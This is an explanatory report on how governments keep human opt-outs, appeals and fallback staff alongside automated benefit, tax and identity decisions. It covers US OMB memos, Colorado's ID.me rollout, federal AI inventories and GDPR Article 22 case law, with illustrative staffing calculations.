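# Human Alternatives and Fallback for Automated Government Decisions

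## What is a human alternative to an automated decision?

A human alternative to an automated decision is a process in which a person, rather than software, handles a case from the start. Automated decisions are those that software makes or largely determines, and governments now use them to settle who receives a benefit, how much tax someone owes and whether a traveller matches a passport. Some laws and policies require agencies to keep people available alongside the software, and there are several ways to do this. An opt-out is a right to choose the human alternative before the system decides. In post-decision review, which includes formal appeals, a person reconsiders the decision. Fallback means the people and procedures that take over when the system fails or makes a mistake, or when the agency switches it off.

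These arrangements need very different numbers of staff. An agency can honour a right of appeal with a handful of reviewers if few people appeal. Deciding every case while the system is down takes nearly as many staff as the agency had before it automated.

### One claim, from application to payment

People who claim unemployment benefits online usually have to create an account first. *Digital Authentication and Identity Proofing in Unemployment Insurance Applications*, from Georgetown University's Beeck Center, covers the 53 US states and territories that run unemployment insurance and reports that 46 agencies require an account before anyone can file. An opt-out, whether a paper form, a phone line or an in-person counter, has to be available at this step or earlier, because people who cannot create the account never reach a decision they could appeal.

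Next, software compares the claim with other records, such as employers' wage reports. The USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *Use of Advanced Automation in SNAP* (2025), a memo on the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program, describes a bot in Georgia that prepares renewal applications. It fills in the household's information and flags any mismatches with the state's existing file. A worker reviews the case before renewing the household's food benefits.

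Either software or a person may make the decision itself. For food benefits, US law requires states to use public employees from a merit system (the ordinary civil-service hiring rules) to interview applicants and determine eligibility, according to USDA Food and Nutrition Service guidance on other kinds of staff. The Service is now reviewing that requirement, and in *Merit Personnel and Waivers* (2026) it invited states to propose trials of non-merit personnel for this work. Trials that use contractors would not in themselves hand decisions to software, but they could change who has the skill to make those decisions.

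A statute can also let software make a decision while naming a human as the legal decision-maker. According to the Australian Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note—Automated decision making* (2026), a law that authorises automated decisions must nominate a natural person with ultimate responsibility. Typically the law treats the system's decision as that person's own, and the person may be the Minister or the head of the department. This establishes whom a court can hold to account, but it does not mean that anyone has examined the case.

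Post-decision review can begin once the agency sends a notice. The USDA Food and Nutrition Service reports that a bot in Texas compares food-benefit files with death records. When it finds a perfect match for someone who lives alone, it updates the case so that a notice of adverse action goes out. If the death record is wrong, the recipient may be the first person to consider the case, after opening the notice.

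Payment is the last step, and a failure at any step calls for fallback. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automated Decision-making* (2025), an Australian guide for agencies, sets the standard that a suitably trained officer can, when required, make the decision manually and explain it to the applicant. A contingency plan is a written and tested plan for continuing the service in this way while the system is unavailable. A fail-safe is a design feature that limits harm when a system malfunctions, and it need not involve a person. For example, software may repeat last week's payment when the wage data fail to arrive, without anyone deciding the claim.

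### Fixed rules and machine learning

Rule-based automation is software that applies rules people wrote, without learning from data. The simplest example is a program that calculates a payment from a formula in legislation. Robotic process automation, in which a bot imitates a clerk's keystrokes in an existing system, is also rule-based. In machine learning, developers train an algorithm on data, often past cases. The algorithm adjusts its internal settings until its outputs fit the data, which produces criteria that nobody has written down.

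The work of the person who takes over a case depends on whether a rule or a learned model flagged it. If a rule holds every claim in which the stated wages differ from the employer's figure by more than $50, a caseworker can redo the subtraction, notice, for example, that the employer reported the wrong month, and release the money. If a learned model instead gives the claim a high fraud score because it resembles earlier frauds, the caseworker has no subtraction to redo and has to decide the claim from the evidence, which probably takes more skill.

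States need only notify the USDA Food and Nutrition Service about the rule-following bots in its list of examples, but they need its approval before using machine learning, which the agency thinks may introduce bias or errors into eligibility decisions.

Fixed rules are also risky, because a wrong rule produces a wrong result in every case it applies to. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel lists a large volume of inaccurate decisions in a short period among the main risks of automation. The Commonwealth Ombudsman warns that correcting errors on that scale can take a lot of time and staff. Requests for a human also arrive all at once after such errors, and a review team sized for a normal workload will fall behind.

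### The 2022 Blueprint

The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022) contains one of the fuller statements of what a human alternative should involve. The white paper sets out five principles, the last of which is "Human Alternatives, Consideration, and Fallback". It covers any computation, not just AI, that makes or aids decisions with a meaningful effect on people's rights, opportunities or access to critical services, including government benefits.

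People should be able to opt out of an automated system in favor of a human alternative "where appropriate", which depends on reasonable expectations in the context and on protecting the public from especially harmful effects. Where the opt-out applies, the White House guidance on the principle calls for a brief, clear notice that it exists. Requesting and using the human alternative should not be unreasonably burdensome, and nobody should be disadvantaged for choosing it.

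The fallback part gives people timely human consideration when a system fails or makes an error, or when they want to contest its effect on them. "Fallback" here therefore includes appeals. Treating appeals separately, as post-decision review, is clearer because an appeal requires a decision, and a system that has stopped doesn't produce one.

Several of the detailed expectations concern staffing. Agencies should staff the review system and check regularly that it is fast enough. Where software can withhold wages or impose an immediate financial penalty, human help should be available at once and, if possible, before the harm. Staff should have recurring training, partly to counter automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output and overlook evidence against it. When a reviewer overrules the software, the agency has to apply the new decision throughout the system and undo the consequences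 of the old one. The human process should also be "maintained", meaning supported for as long as the automated system is in use. This is likely to be the expensive part, because agencies usually automate in the hope of employing fewer caseworkers.

The White House guidance also proposes regular public reporting of aggregate statistics on who chooses the human alternative, the number and type of requests for human consideration, any repeated requests, and mean and maximum waiting times. Reporting both times is sensible because a mean can hide a very long wait. If nine people wait ten minutes and a tenth waits ten hours, the mean is only 69 minutes. But the list omits the number of trained staff and how many cases they could decide if the software stopped, so an agency could report excellent waiting times for years without knowing either.

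The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy described the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights as "non-binding" and wrote that it creates no right enforceable against the United States. The text is now on an archived Biden White House website that is no longer updated. The Office of Management and Budget issues binding instructions to federal agencies through memoranda. Their strictest requirements apply only to "high-impact AI", meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect rights or safety.

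### Colorado's identity check

One White House example of a failure is a Colorado unemployment system that required applicants to have a smartphone to prove their identity, with no human option "readily available". Local reporting supports most of this account but adds a complication.

In April 2021 Colorado began to require unemployment claimants to verify their identity through ID.me, a private company whose software compares a person's face with an identity document. The main process required a smartphone, which about 15 percent of the US population did not own, according to the Associated Press' *System for unemployment benefits exposes digital divide*. The human alternative was a video interview with a person, for which claimants often waited five hours or longer in an online queue, according to CPR News (2021), the newsroom of Colorado Public Radio. The interview required a computer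 with a webcam. In June the state let claimants use a computer for the automated check as well, though they still needed a webcam (CPR News, 2021).

The state had a real fraud problem. A labor department official told CPR News that the agency had kept $502 million from going to fake accounts. Average weekly payouts fell from $176 million to about $110 million in the month after the new check began, and officials thought ID.me was the main cause. CPR News could not establish how much of that drop came from stopping fraud and how much came from honest claimants getting stuck in the process.

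CPR News' *No Internet, No Unemployment* (2021) describes the case of Bill Baine, a 74-year-old tractor driver and an honest claimant. The software rejected images of his face, and his benefits stopped in March. When he called the state hotline, he was told it had nothing to do with ID.me. A call-centre agent booked him an appointment at a county workforce center, where nobody knew how to help. At home he had only a phone with a weak signal, and the queue timer never moved. A reporter eventually drove with him to a library and lent him a laptop. After he had waited for hours, a contractor appeared on the screen, looked at his driving licence, asked for some personal details and approved him, all in about three minutes.

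The White House drafters seem to have regarded Colorado as an exception, since they wrote that paper and phone processes for benefits were generally still in place. But the Beeck Center's *Unemployment Insurance Technology Pain Points Across Three States* lists among claimants' problems the lack of any alternative when online processes fail. According to the National Employment Law Project's page *ID Verification*, the US Department of Labor began offering states another option in July 2023, identity checks through the government's own Login.gov service and the Postal Service, and Arkansas and Hawaii use them.

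### Four tests of manual capacity

Baine spoke to several people before he reached one who could help, so the mere presence of a person is a poor measure. What counts is manual capacity: the trained staff, procedures, records access and legal authority needed to decide cases without the system, measured in cases per week. A complaint channel is a place to object to a decision that lacks the staff or authority to decide cases afresh in any number. Four questions separate them:

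1. Are there enough people with the training to decide cases?
2. Can they see the records?
3. Can they change the result?
4. How many cases can they decide in a week?

Colorado's hotline did badly on the first three. In CBS News' *Colorado Unemployment Claimants Struggling With ID.me Verification Stuck With No Income*, claimant Rachel Hall recalled staff telling her they had no training on ID.me and no internal access to the system. That is one person's recollection, but it fits Baine's account. For Hall and Baine, the hotline could only take complaints, though CPR News found that state call centres had helped about 2,200 people with ID.me by July.

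ID.me's video interviewers were a better alternative because they had training and could see the file. The state told The Colorado Sun (2021) that 98 percent of people who reached an interviewer with their documents in order passed. But the interviewers could only decide questions of identity. The state ran nearly 60 fraud alerts of its own, and any of them could hold up payment to someone an interviewer had approved.

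The interviewers fell short on the fourth question. According to The Colorado Sun, about 85 percent of claimants finished in five to fifteen minutes without staff, and the other 15 percent needed a person. ID.me had too few interviewers for them until it hired 100 more employees, after which the wait fell from more than five hours to about two. The company told CBS News this happened because several states had sent it months' or even a full year's worth of claimants at once. This is plausible, and it shows why a weekly figure means little unless it is compared with the largest load that might arrive.

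### An illustrative agency

An imaginary benefits agency makes the scale easier to see. All its figures are invented for illustration. It receives 2,000 claims a week. Deciding one by hand takes 1.5 hours, and each caseworker has 30 hours a week for casework once training, leave and meetings have taken their share. Before automation the agency therefore needs

2,000 claims × 1.5 hours = 3,000 hours a week, and 3,000 ÷ 30 = 100 caseworkers.

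Put the other way round, one caseworker decides 20 claims a week.

The agency now automates its process so that software decides 85 percent of claims and people decide the remaining 15 percent. This split comes from Colorado, where people did a short identity check rather than decide a whole claim, so it is only a round number here. Deciding the remaining 300 claims a week by hand takes 450 hours, or 15 caseworkers. The agency would need more than 15 if it also gave people some ordinary claims that the software could have decided. The proportion of ordinary claims handled this way would be its manual share.

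Suppose the agency keeps 15 caseworkers and adds five phone staff who can log objections but cannot open or change a file. Callers can now reach 20 people, up from perhaps 15, but the agency can still process only 300 claims a week by hand. If the software stops on a Monday and the caseworkers can work without it, 1,700 of that week's claimants will have no decision by Friday.

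## What do United States federal rules require?

Federal agencies in the United States must offer people a human review of important AI-based decisions "when appropriate", but since April 2025 they no longer have to offer a general opt-out. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agencies' spending and management, sets these rules in memos. The Trump administration's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (M-25-21, 2025) replaced the Biden administration's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (M-24-10, 2024).

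Much of M-24-10 survives in M-25-21, including testing before launch, impact assessments and training. The clauses on human alternatives changed more:

| Clause | M-24-10 (March 2024) | M-25-21 (April 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Opt-out to a person | Agencies must offer one "where practicable", with exceptions and waivers | No general duty; a condition of exempt pilots, "when possible" |
| Review and appeal | Agencies must provide human consideration "where practicable" | Agencies must provide human review and a chance to appeal "when appropriate" |
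| Notice of an adverse decision involving AI | Agencies must notify the person | No such duty |
| Fail-safe | Agencies must have one where a person cannot step in immediately | Agencies must have one "when practicable" |
| AI that breaks the rules | Agencies must stop using it from 1 December 2024 until it complies | Agencies must safely discontinue it from 3 April 2026 |
| Number of staff | No minimum | No minimum |

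### The opt-out in M-24-10

The opt-out covered "rights-impacting" AI, meaning AI whose output was a principal basis for a decision with a significant effect on someone's civil rights, equal opportunities or access to critical government services. OMB told agencies to give people a convenient, prominent and accessible way to opt out of the AI in favor of a human alternative. It considered this especially important where the lack of an alternative would limit access to a service. Colorado's claimants without smartphones were in roughly that position, but M-24-10 applied only to federal agencies, and a state agency ran their system.

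Agencies did not have to offer an opt-out if they used the AI solely to deal with fraud or cybersecurity incidents, or to conduct a criminal investigation. The fraud exception makes sense because people committing fraud would opt out of fraud checks. It is less clear whether the exception covers identity checks, because agencies often introduce them to stop fraud, as Colorado did, but honest applicants have to pass them too. OMB noted that other federal guidance might still require an opt-out when agencies verify identity with biometrics, such as a face scan.

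Each agency also has a Chief AI Officer, a senior official who promotes AI and oversees its risks. That officer could waive the opt-out by demonstrating that a human alternative would make the service less fair, for instance by having a disparate impact on a protected group. This is a reasonable ground if caseworkers are more biased than the software. The officer could also waive the opt-out if it would impose "undue hardship" on the agency, which is more troubling. An agency that still has 100 caseworkers can offer a human alternative at little extra cost. One that has cut its staff to 15 would have to hire people, so the agency least able to handle cases manually has the strongest claim to a waiver.

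Agencies had until 1 December 2024 to comply with the opt-out requirement, and OMB replaced the memo four months later. BABL AI's *Federal Agencies Double AI Use Cases in 2024* reports that OMB granted year-long extensions for 206 uses of AI, so some of these may never have had to meet the requirement. The IRS had at least planned for opt-outs, since the contents list of its *Artificial Intelligence Governance and Principles*, interim guidance for its staff manual, includes a heading for opt-out options.

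### The opt-out that remains

In M-25-21, OMB mentions opting out only in its rules for pilots. An agency can run a pilot of high-impact AI without the minimum practices if the pilot is limited in scale and duration and the Chief AI Officer certifies and tracks it. People who may interact with the AI should be able to opt into and out of the pilot "when possible", with enough notice to make an informed decision. The agency should still apply the minimum practices where practicable.

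A person may have a better claim to a human alternative during a small trial than after the agency has extended the system to everyone. This makes some sense because consent partly makes up for the safeguards that a pilot lacks. But none of the safeguards that apply after the pilot lets a person avoid the AI from the start. Agencies can still keep an opt-out voluntarily, and OMB encourages them to develop their own practices beyond the minimum.

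### Review after the decision

OMB's M-24-10 required agencies to have a "fallback and escalation system" for people who wanted to appeal or contest the AI's effect on them. This meant review after a decision, not a backup for software failure. Agencies could expand an existing appeals process to meet the requirement. Where an appeal was impracticable or the law ruled it out, OMB required agencies to create another form of human oversight.

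M-25-21 gives people affected by AI-enabled decisions "access to a timely human review" and a chance to appeal negative impacts. Agencies can again adapt an existing process, and they should avoid burdening the person unnecessarily. The requirement now applies "when appropriate" instead of "where practicable". This changes the test from mainly whether an agency can provide a review to whether it should, though both wordings leave that decision largely to the agency.

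The loss of the notice requirement may matter more than this change of wording. M-24-10 required an agency to tell people when its use of AI led to an adverse decision about them, such as a denial of benefits, and to explain how to contact the agency and, where applicable, how to appeal. A claimant denied benefits today may still have a right to appeal under the programme's ordinary rules. But if the denial letter does not mention AI, the claimant has no reason to ask the reviewer to check what the AI did.

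Neither memo defines "timely". The imaginary benefits agency, whose software decides 1,700 claims a week, shows how much depends on that word. Suppose 5 percent of those claimants ask for a review:

1,700 × 0.05 = 85 reviews a week, and 85 × 1.5 hours = 127.5 hours, or a little over four caseworkers.

If the agency assigns one caseworker to the job, that person completes 20 reviews a week and the backlog grows by 65. After ten weeks, 650 people are waiting, though the agency could still truthfully report that it has an appeal process.

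### Switching the system off

M-24-10 required a fail-safe for decisions in which a person could not practicably intervene immediately. M-25-21 requires a fail-safe only when practicable and consistent with "existing agency practices". OMB's example in both memos is an automatic safety mechanism that has to act before anyone could approve it.

The duty to discontinue AI bears more directly on whether agencies can decide cases manually. Under M-25-21, agencies must have a plan to stop using high-impact AI that is not performing at an appropriate level, and they must safely discontinue any high-impact use that fails to meet the minimum practices. A contingency plan also needs to cover who will decide cases after a system is switched off. A footnote to OMB's M-24-10 made agencies responsible for decommissioning existing AI "without significant disruptions to essential government functions",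 but M-25-21 requires only that they discontinue it "safely".

If the imaginary agency discontinued its software, it would need 85 more caseworkers, so it would probably ask for a waiver instead. Both memos let the Chief AI Officer waive a minimum practice that would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations", and losing 85 percent of its decisions would surely qualify. OMB's strongest sanction is therefore least credible against agencies that can't manage without their software.

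### What both memos leave out

Both OMB memos exclude from their definition of AI robotic process automation and other systems whose behaviour people have defined entirely by rules. Even a very simple learned model counts as AI. The memos would not cover the Texas bot that matches food-benefit files with death records, both because it follows fixed rules and because a state runs it. If a federal agency built the same bot and cut off benefits to living people by mistake, neither memo would require the agency to do anything for them.

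OMB also explained in a footnote that M-25-21 binds only agencies and gives people outside government no rights to enforce. A claimant who never gets a human review would have to rely on another law, such as the benefit programme's appeal provisions. OMB and the agency's own Chief AI Officer, whose job includes promoting AI adoption, are responsible for enforcing the memo.

Neither memo sets a staffing level. Both require the people who operate the AI to be trained to interpret its output and act on it, which is a different skill from deciding a claim without the AI. Unlike M-25-21, M-24-10 named automation bias as something the training should combat. M-25-21 requires each impact assessment to include the AI's direct costs and expected savings. In a benefits office, much of the saving is likely to be caseworkers' time, but the memo does not require an agency to estimate how many caseworkers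 it would need if the AI stopped.

### The deadline of 3 April 2026

OMB gave agencies 365 days, until 3 April 2026, to put the minimum practices in place. The public can follow their progress through the inventories of AI uses that most agencies must publish each year. The Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies are exempt. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) lists nine risk-management questions that agencies must answer for every fully deployed high-impact use. One is a multiple-choice question about whether there is an established appeal process, and another is about the fail-safe. None of the nine covers opt-outs, the number of reviewers or how many cases they handle, although the 2022 Blueprint had proposed publishing figures on requests and waiting times.

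FedScoop, a news site that covers federal technology, contacted 28 agencies about the deadline and reported mixed results in *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. The Department of Labor said it had put all the required practices in place and had paused or stopped any use that fell short. The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) filled in all nine answers for its 90 deployed high-impact uses. Four others became exempt because the VA retired them or moved them to pre-deployment. The Department of State's two remaining high-impact uses met some of the requirements, but its inventory had no information about an appeal process for either.

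An empty field is weak evidence that no appeal exists, because an agency may have an ordinary appeals process that nobody entered in the spreadsheet. A completed field can also be misleading. NASA told FedScoop that its one high-impact use had proper guardrails, but its inventory listed the monitoring as in progress and the independent review as incomplete.

Several large departments, including Justice, Homeland Security, and Health and Human Services, had neither updated their inventories nor replied to FedScoop. Those three account for 171 of the government's 445 high-impact uses, or 38 percent, according to *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, a website by AI Analytics that uses OMB data. Some of those uses were still in development and had no deadline. The Environmental Protection Agency was late with one deployed system and kept working on its entries. EPA's *Artificial Intelligence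 Use Case Inventory* (2026) links to a version of the file dated 4 May.

Few agencies used waivers. The Department of Energy had one for a document-search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory. It covered the independent review requirement rather than the appeals requirement. The department had classified the tool as not high-impact, so it is unclear why it needed a waiver.

### Sixteen established appeals

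OMB combined the agencies' inventories into one public file, which it last updated on 14 April 2026, according to Government Executive (2026). AI Analytics sorted the answers about appeals for the 445 high-impact uses:

| Is there an appeal process? | High-impact uses |
|---|---|
| Established | 16 |
| In progress | 78 |
| Not applicable | 34 |
| Not stated | 317 |

The 445 systems include pilots and systems that agencies had not yet deployed, and OMB did not require answers for those, so the count of 16 does not mean that only 16 comply. AI Analytics also mistakenly states that roughly seven in ten agencies "have said nothing at all", when the figure refers to systems.

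Of the 128 uses for which agencies gave an answer, only one in eight had an established appeal process, and agencies regarded an appeal as not applicable for about a quarter. By comparison, agencies reported an established fail-safe for 37 uses and established operator training for 45. Of the eight safeguards that AI Analytics counted, appeals had the fewest established processes and the most "not applicable" answers, including some worded "Appeal Precluded by Law".

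Even these figures may be out of date. VA alone had filled in its answers for 90 systems by April, and it told FedScoop it had complied. That is hard to reconcile with 16 established appeals across the government, unless most of VA's answers were not "yes" or OMB compiled the file before receiving them.

### Which systems count as high-impact

An agency can avoid the appeal requirements by deciding that a system is not high-impact. M-25-21 lists purposes that OMB presumes to be high-impact, including deciding eligibility for federal benefits and detecting fraud in government services. An official can rebut the presumption by explaining in writing that the AI's output is not a "principal basis" for a decision. Under M-24-10, only the Chief AI Officer could do this, after a documented risk assessment, and had to report it to OMB within 30 days. M-25-21 lets "an appropriate agency official"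 make the determination and notify the Chief AI Officer.

Agencies have used this route much more than waivers. Of the roughly 3,600 entries in the combined inventory, 110 are labeled "presumed high-impact but determined not", according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. High-impact uses made up 12 percent of the total, down from roughly 16 percent under the equivalent labels in 2024. Part of the fall comes from NASA, which reported 425 uses, many of them in research, up from 18 the year before. Without NASA, the share would be about 14 percent.

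Valerie Wirtschafter, a researcher at the Brookings Institution, told FedScoop that the "principal basis" test was "extremely narrow". Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's policies, thought it would be easier to determine whether the AI was part of the decision-making process at all. That test, however, would also cover many minor tools. Under the current test, an agency can easily claim on paper that AI was not the principal basis for a decision, because in most offices a person signs it.

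Only two of the nearly 450 AI uses listed by the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) are high-impact, according to FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS's AI uses are 'high impact'*. The share was 36 percent at the Department of Justice and 59 percent at the Department of Veterans Affairs. Both HHS systems were still in development, so the department did not have to answer the question about appeals for any deployed system.

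One of the uses that HHS no longer treats as risky is a tool that helps its refugee office check information about children separated from their parents. The department labelled it "safety-impacting" in 2024. HHS now argues that the tool only extracts data from scanned notices and is not a principal basis for any decision. A similar tool processes the hundreds of reports that arrive each day about the safety of children who have left the office's care. HHS blamed the backlog of reports partly on a staff shortage on the team that reads them. The 2024 entry for what appears to be the same project described the AI as recommending which reports to prioritise, but the 2025 entry does not mention this.

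FedScoop could not establish whether HHS had misclassified anything, and the department did not answer its questions. The argument about data extraction may well be right for a tool that only copies names and dates into a database. It is weaker for a planned system that would read nursing and health-service scholarship essays and "do the first cut at scoring". HHS did not list that system as even presumptively high-impact.

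### Homeland Security's July inventory

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) published its updated AI inventory in July 2026, about three months late. FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* reports that DHS both raised and lowered systems' impact classifications. The one system it raised to high-impact was "Answer Engine", a screening tool at the Transportation Security Administration (TSA). DHS supplied information about the tool's safeguards but marked an appeal process as not applicable.

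M-25-21 permits this answer, since OMB requires appeals only "when appropriate". The answer is still hard to reconcile with the high-impact label. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, pointed out that the tool could contribute to someone being detained or losing the freedom to travel. Such a traveller might have other remedies, but the inventory entry doesn't give that as the reason.

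DHS also downgraded other systems, which took them outside the rules. Customs and Border Protection downgraded a mobile identity tool for travellers without giving a reason and deleted the safeguard information it had previously entered. M-25-21 requires agencies to publish a summary and justification of each such determination, as far as the law allows, so the entry looks deficient unless the justification appears elsewhere. The department did explain its downgrade of a visa database with facial recognition, describing it as an advanced search function.

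Immigration and Customs Enforcement moved a licence-plate reader back to "pilot" and removed its safeguard fields, although the department had listed the tool as operational since September 2025. The pilot exemption requires limited scale and duration, and people should be able to opt out when possible. Drivers probably could not opt out of a camera that reads passing licence plates, and probably would not know about it.

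### The hiring memo of August 2026

M-25-21 was still in force in late August 2026, when the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, issued advice on applying it to federal hiring. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026) reports that OPM wanted to reassure "overly cautious" agencies. OPM concluded that several common uses of AI, including helping to evaluate applicants, are generally not high-impact.

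OPM treats a use of AI differently depending on how the human official reviews its output. If the official independently reviews the supporting data, evaluates the reasoning and then adopts the AI's work, that review justifies the decision, and the AI's output is generally not the decision's principal basis. If officials approve the output without looking at the underlying record, agencies must treat the use as high-impact, according to MeriTalk's *OPM Tells Agencies to Expand AI Across Federal Hiring*. In either case, agencies must keep existing ways to seek reconsideration of an adverse eligibility decision available.

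This is a better test than whether a person signed the form, but it requires staff. Quinn Anex-Ries, also of the Center for Democracy & Technology, objected that AI summaries and recommendations about a candidate can heavily influence the result even when an official makes the decision. An official with too many files to review carefully is especially likely to rely on them.

OPM's advice concerns hiring, but the same reasoning gives a rough check on any agency that claims its AI only assists people. Suppose the imaginary agency says that caseworkers independently review each of the 1,700 claims its software handles, and that a proper review takes half an hour:

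1,700 × 0.5 hours = 850 hours a week, and 850 ÷ 30 = 28.3, so the agency needs 29 caseworkers for the reviews.

Its 15 caseworkers already spend all their time on claims that the software can't decide, so nobody has time to do the reviews. By OPM's reasoning, the software is therefore high-impact.

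## What does Article 22 of the GDPR require of public bodies?

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main law on personal data, prohibits organisations from using software alone to make important decisions about people unless one of three exceptions applies. Unlike the OMB memos, it gives people rights they can enforce in court. But a national parliament can lift the prohibition for public bodies by passing a law that authorises the automation and contains "suitable measures" to protect people. How many caseworkers a European agency must keep therefore depends more on national law than on Article 22.

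### What the prohibition covers

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), better known as the SCHUFA judgment, the Court of Justice of the EU identified three conditions for the prohibition to apply. There must be a decision, it must rest solely on automated processing, and it must have legal effects on the person or affect them in a similarly significant way. Granting or refusing a benefit changes what the state legally owes someone, so a benefits agency's decisions will nearly always meet the last condition. The wording does not distinguish favourable decisions from unfavourable ones, so an agency that automates only its approvals probably needs an exception too.

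The German legal commentary *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)* explains that the prohibition does not depend on how complex a program is and can cover simple if-then decisions, such as those of a billing program. Article 22 would apply if a European agency ran the Texas bot that acts on death records and no person checked the match. OMB's memos, by contrast, exclude fixed-rule bots.

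Agencies have more room to argue about whether a decision is "solely" automated. In joint guidelines revised in 2018, the EU's data protection authorities took the view that Article 22 still applies when human involvement is only a token gesture. For a decision to fall outside Article 22, in their view, the person reviewing it must have the authority and competence to change it and must consider the relevant data. OPM's test for American hiring is similar. Officials who consider the data may still miss the software's mistakes.

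The SCHUFA judges also described Article 22 as a "prohibition in principle", which organisations can break even if nobody complains. This has large consequences for staffing. Suppose the imaginary benefits agency has no authorising law. A person then has to be genuinely involved in all 1,700 weekly claims that its software would otherwise decide alone. If half an hour is enough for each of those, and the other 300 claims still take 1.5 hours:

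(1,700 × 0.5 hours) + (300 × 1.5 hours) = 1,300 hours a week, and 1,300 ÷ 30 = 43.3, so the agency needs 44 caseworkers.

If a law authorised the automated decisions, the agency could manage with 15 caseworkers, plus however many reviewers the law's safeguards require. Until parliament passes such a law, Article 22's prohibition comes closer than anything in the OMB memos to requiring an agency to keep caseworkers.

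### The SCHUFA score

SCHUFA is a German company that calculates scores to predict, among other things, whether people will repay loans. A lender refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to erase some that she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the details as a trade secret. It also argued that it made no decisions, because it only supplied information and its customers decided whether to lend.

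The Court of Justice of the EU disagreed. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The judges held that where a score plays such a "determining role", calculating it is already an automated decision under Article 22. They were worried that counting only the bank's refusal as the decision would leave a gap in protection. SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the bank generally could not because it lacked the information.

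The same reasoning could apply when one public body scores people for another, such as a central fraud unit that sends risk scores to benefits offices. On the day of the judgment, Hamburg's data protection commissioner discussed what it meant for AI systems that help to prepare decisions, according to DataGuidance's *Hamburg*. But the Court relied on the German court's account of how strongly lenders draw on the scores, as Verfassungsblog (2023), a site for academic comment on constitutional law, pointed out. A benefits office whose officials often depart from the fraud score would have a good argument that the score does not determine its decisions, but it would need records to prove that they do.

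The judgment may also send people to an organisation that is badly placed to help them. Where the GDPR provides for human intervention, the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to use the personal data, must provide it. Someone at the fraud unit could recalculate a score but could not award the benefit. Colorado's video interviewers had the same problem because they could not release payments.

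### Why public bodies need a national law

Article 22 permits fully automated decisions if they are necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises them, or if the person explicitly consents. The contract exception rarely helps a tax or benefits agency, because tax, for example, is not owed under a contract. Consent is also doubtful, because a claimant who needs the money for rent can hardly refuse. The GDPR's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before its articles, warn against relying on consent where there is a clear imbalance of power, such as when a public authority is involved.

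The remaining exception is authorisation by law, which the recitals expressly mention for purposes including monitoring fraud and tax evasion. The law that authorises the decisions must also lay down suitable safeguards. In SCHUFA, the court added that a national law cannot authorise processing that breaks the GDPR's general principles, such as the accuracy of data.

An agency that bases an automated decision on health data, as it would if it automated disability benefits, also needs either the person's explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. It needs safeguards in both cases. Parliaments can restrict Article 22 itself under Article 23, but only if the restrictions are necessary and proportionate and respect the essence of people's rights.

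### The missing right to a human

Article 22(3) gives people the right to obtain human intervention, to express their point of view and to contest the decision, but only for decisions made under the contract and consent exceptions. A benefit claimant whose agency relies on legal authorisation therefore lacks the express right to human intervention that a bank's customer has, and is entitled only to whatever "suitable measures" the national law provides.

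The EU made the right to human intervention explicit in a separate data protection directive for police and criminal justice, adopted on the same day as the GDPR. Article 11 of that directive, which the UK's legislation website reproduces under *CHAPTER II Principles* (2020), requires any law that authorises automated decisions to provide "at least the right to obtain human intervention". On the text alone, people have a clearer right to human intervention when police use software to make decisions about them than when benefits agencies do.

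The Court of Justice of the EU has since narrowed this gap. In SCHUFA, it read "suitable measures" in the light of the recitals to include at least the rights to human intervention, to express a view and to challenge the decision. This passage is not part of the Court's formal answer to the German court, and the case concerned a private company, but national courts would find it hard to ignore. Official guidance can be weaker. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling* states that the safeguards "may include" human intervention.

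The GDPR does not define human intervention or set a number of staff, but it does set a deadline. Under Article 12(3), an organisation has one month to tell someone what it has done about a request under Article 22. It can take two more months if the requests are complex or numerous. The imaginary agency's single reviewer completes 20 cases a week while the backlog grows by 65, so after four weeks:

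There are 4 × 65 = 260 people waiting, so the next person to ask will wait 260 ÷ 20 = 13 weeks, or about three months.

Anyone who asks later than that will wait longer than the extended deadline. A regulator could reasonably conclude that the agency needs more reviewers. The agency might reply that the deadline applies only to requests under Article 22(3), not to those under national law, and the text partly supports that reading.

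### Explaining a refusal

People also need to know why the software decided as it did, or they will struggle to tell a reviewer what to look for. In the Court of Justice of the EU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone operator refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit company Dun & Bradstreet rated her finances as too weak. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight. The Vienna court found that the information she received suggested she was creditworthy.

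The Court held that CK had a "genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism worked and of its result. This right is mainly meant to let people state their view and contest the decision. A company cannot satisfy it by sending a complex formula or by describing every step of the calculation, because neither is concise and intelligible. The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell someone how far a change in their data would have changed the result. For example, a benefits agency could write that it would have approved a claim if the recorded weekly wages had been €60 lower, and the claimant could then check the recorded wages.

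The Court also dealt with trade secrets, which matter to public bodies that buy software from private suppliers. An organisation that considers the information a trade secret has to give it to the regulator or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides.

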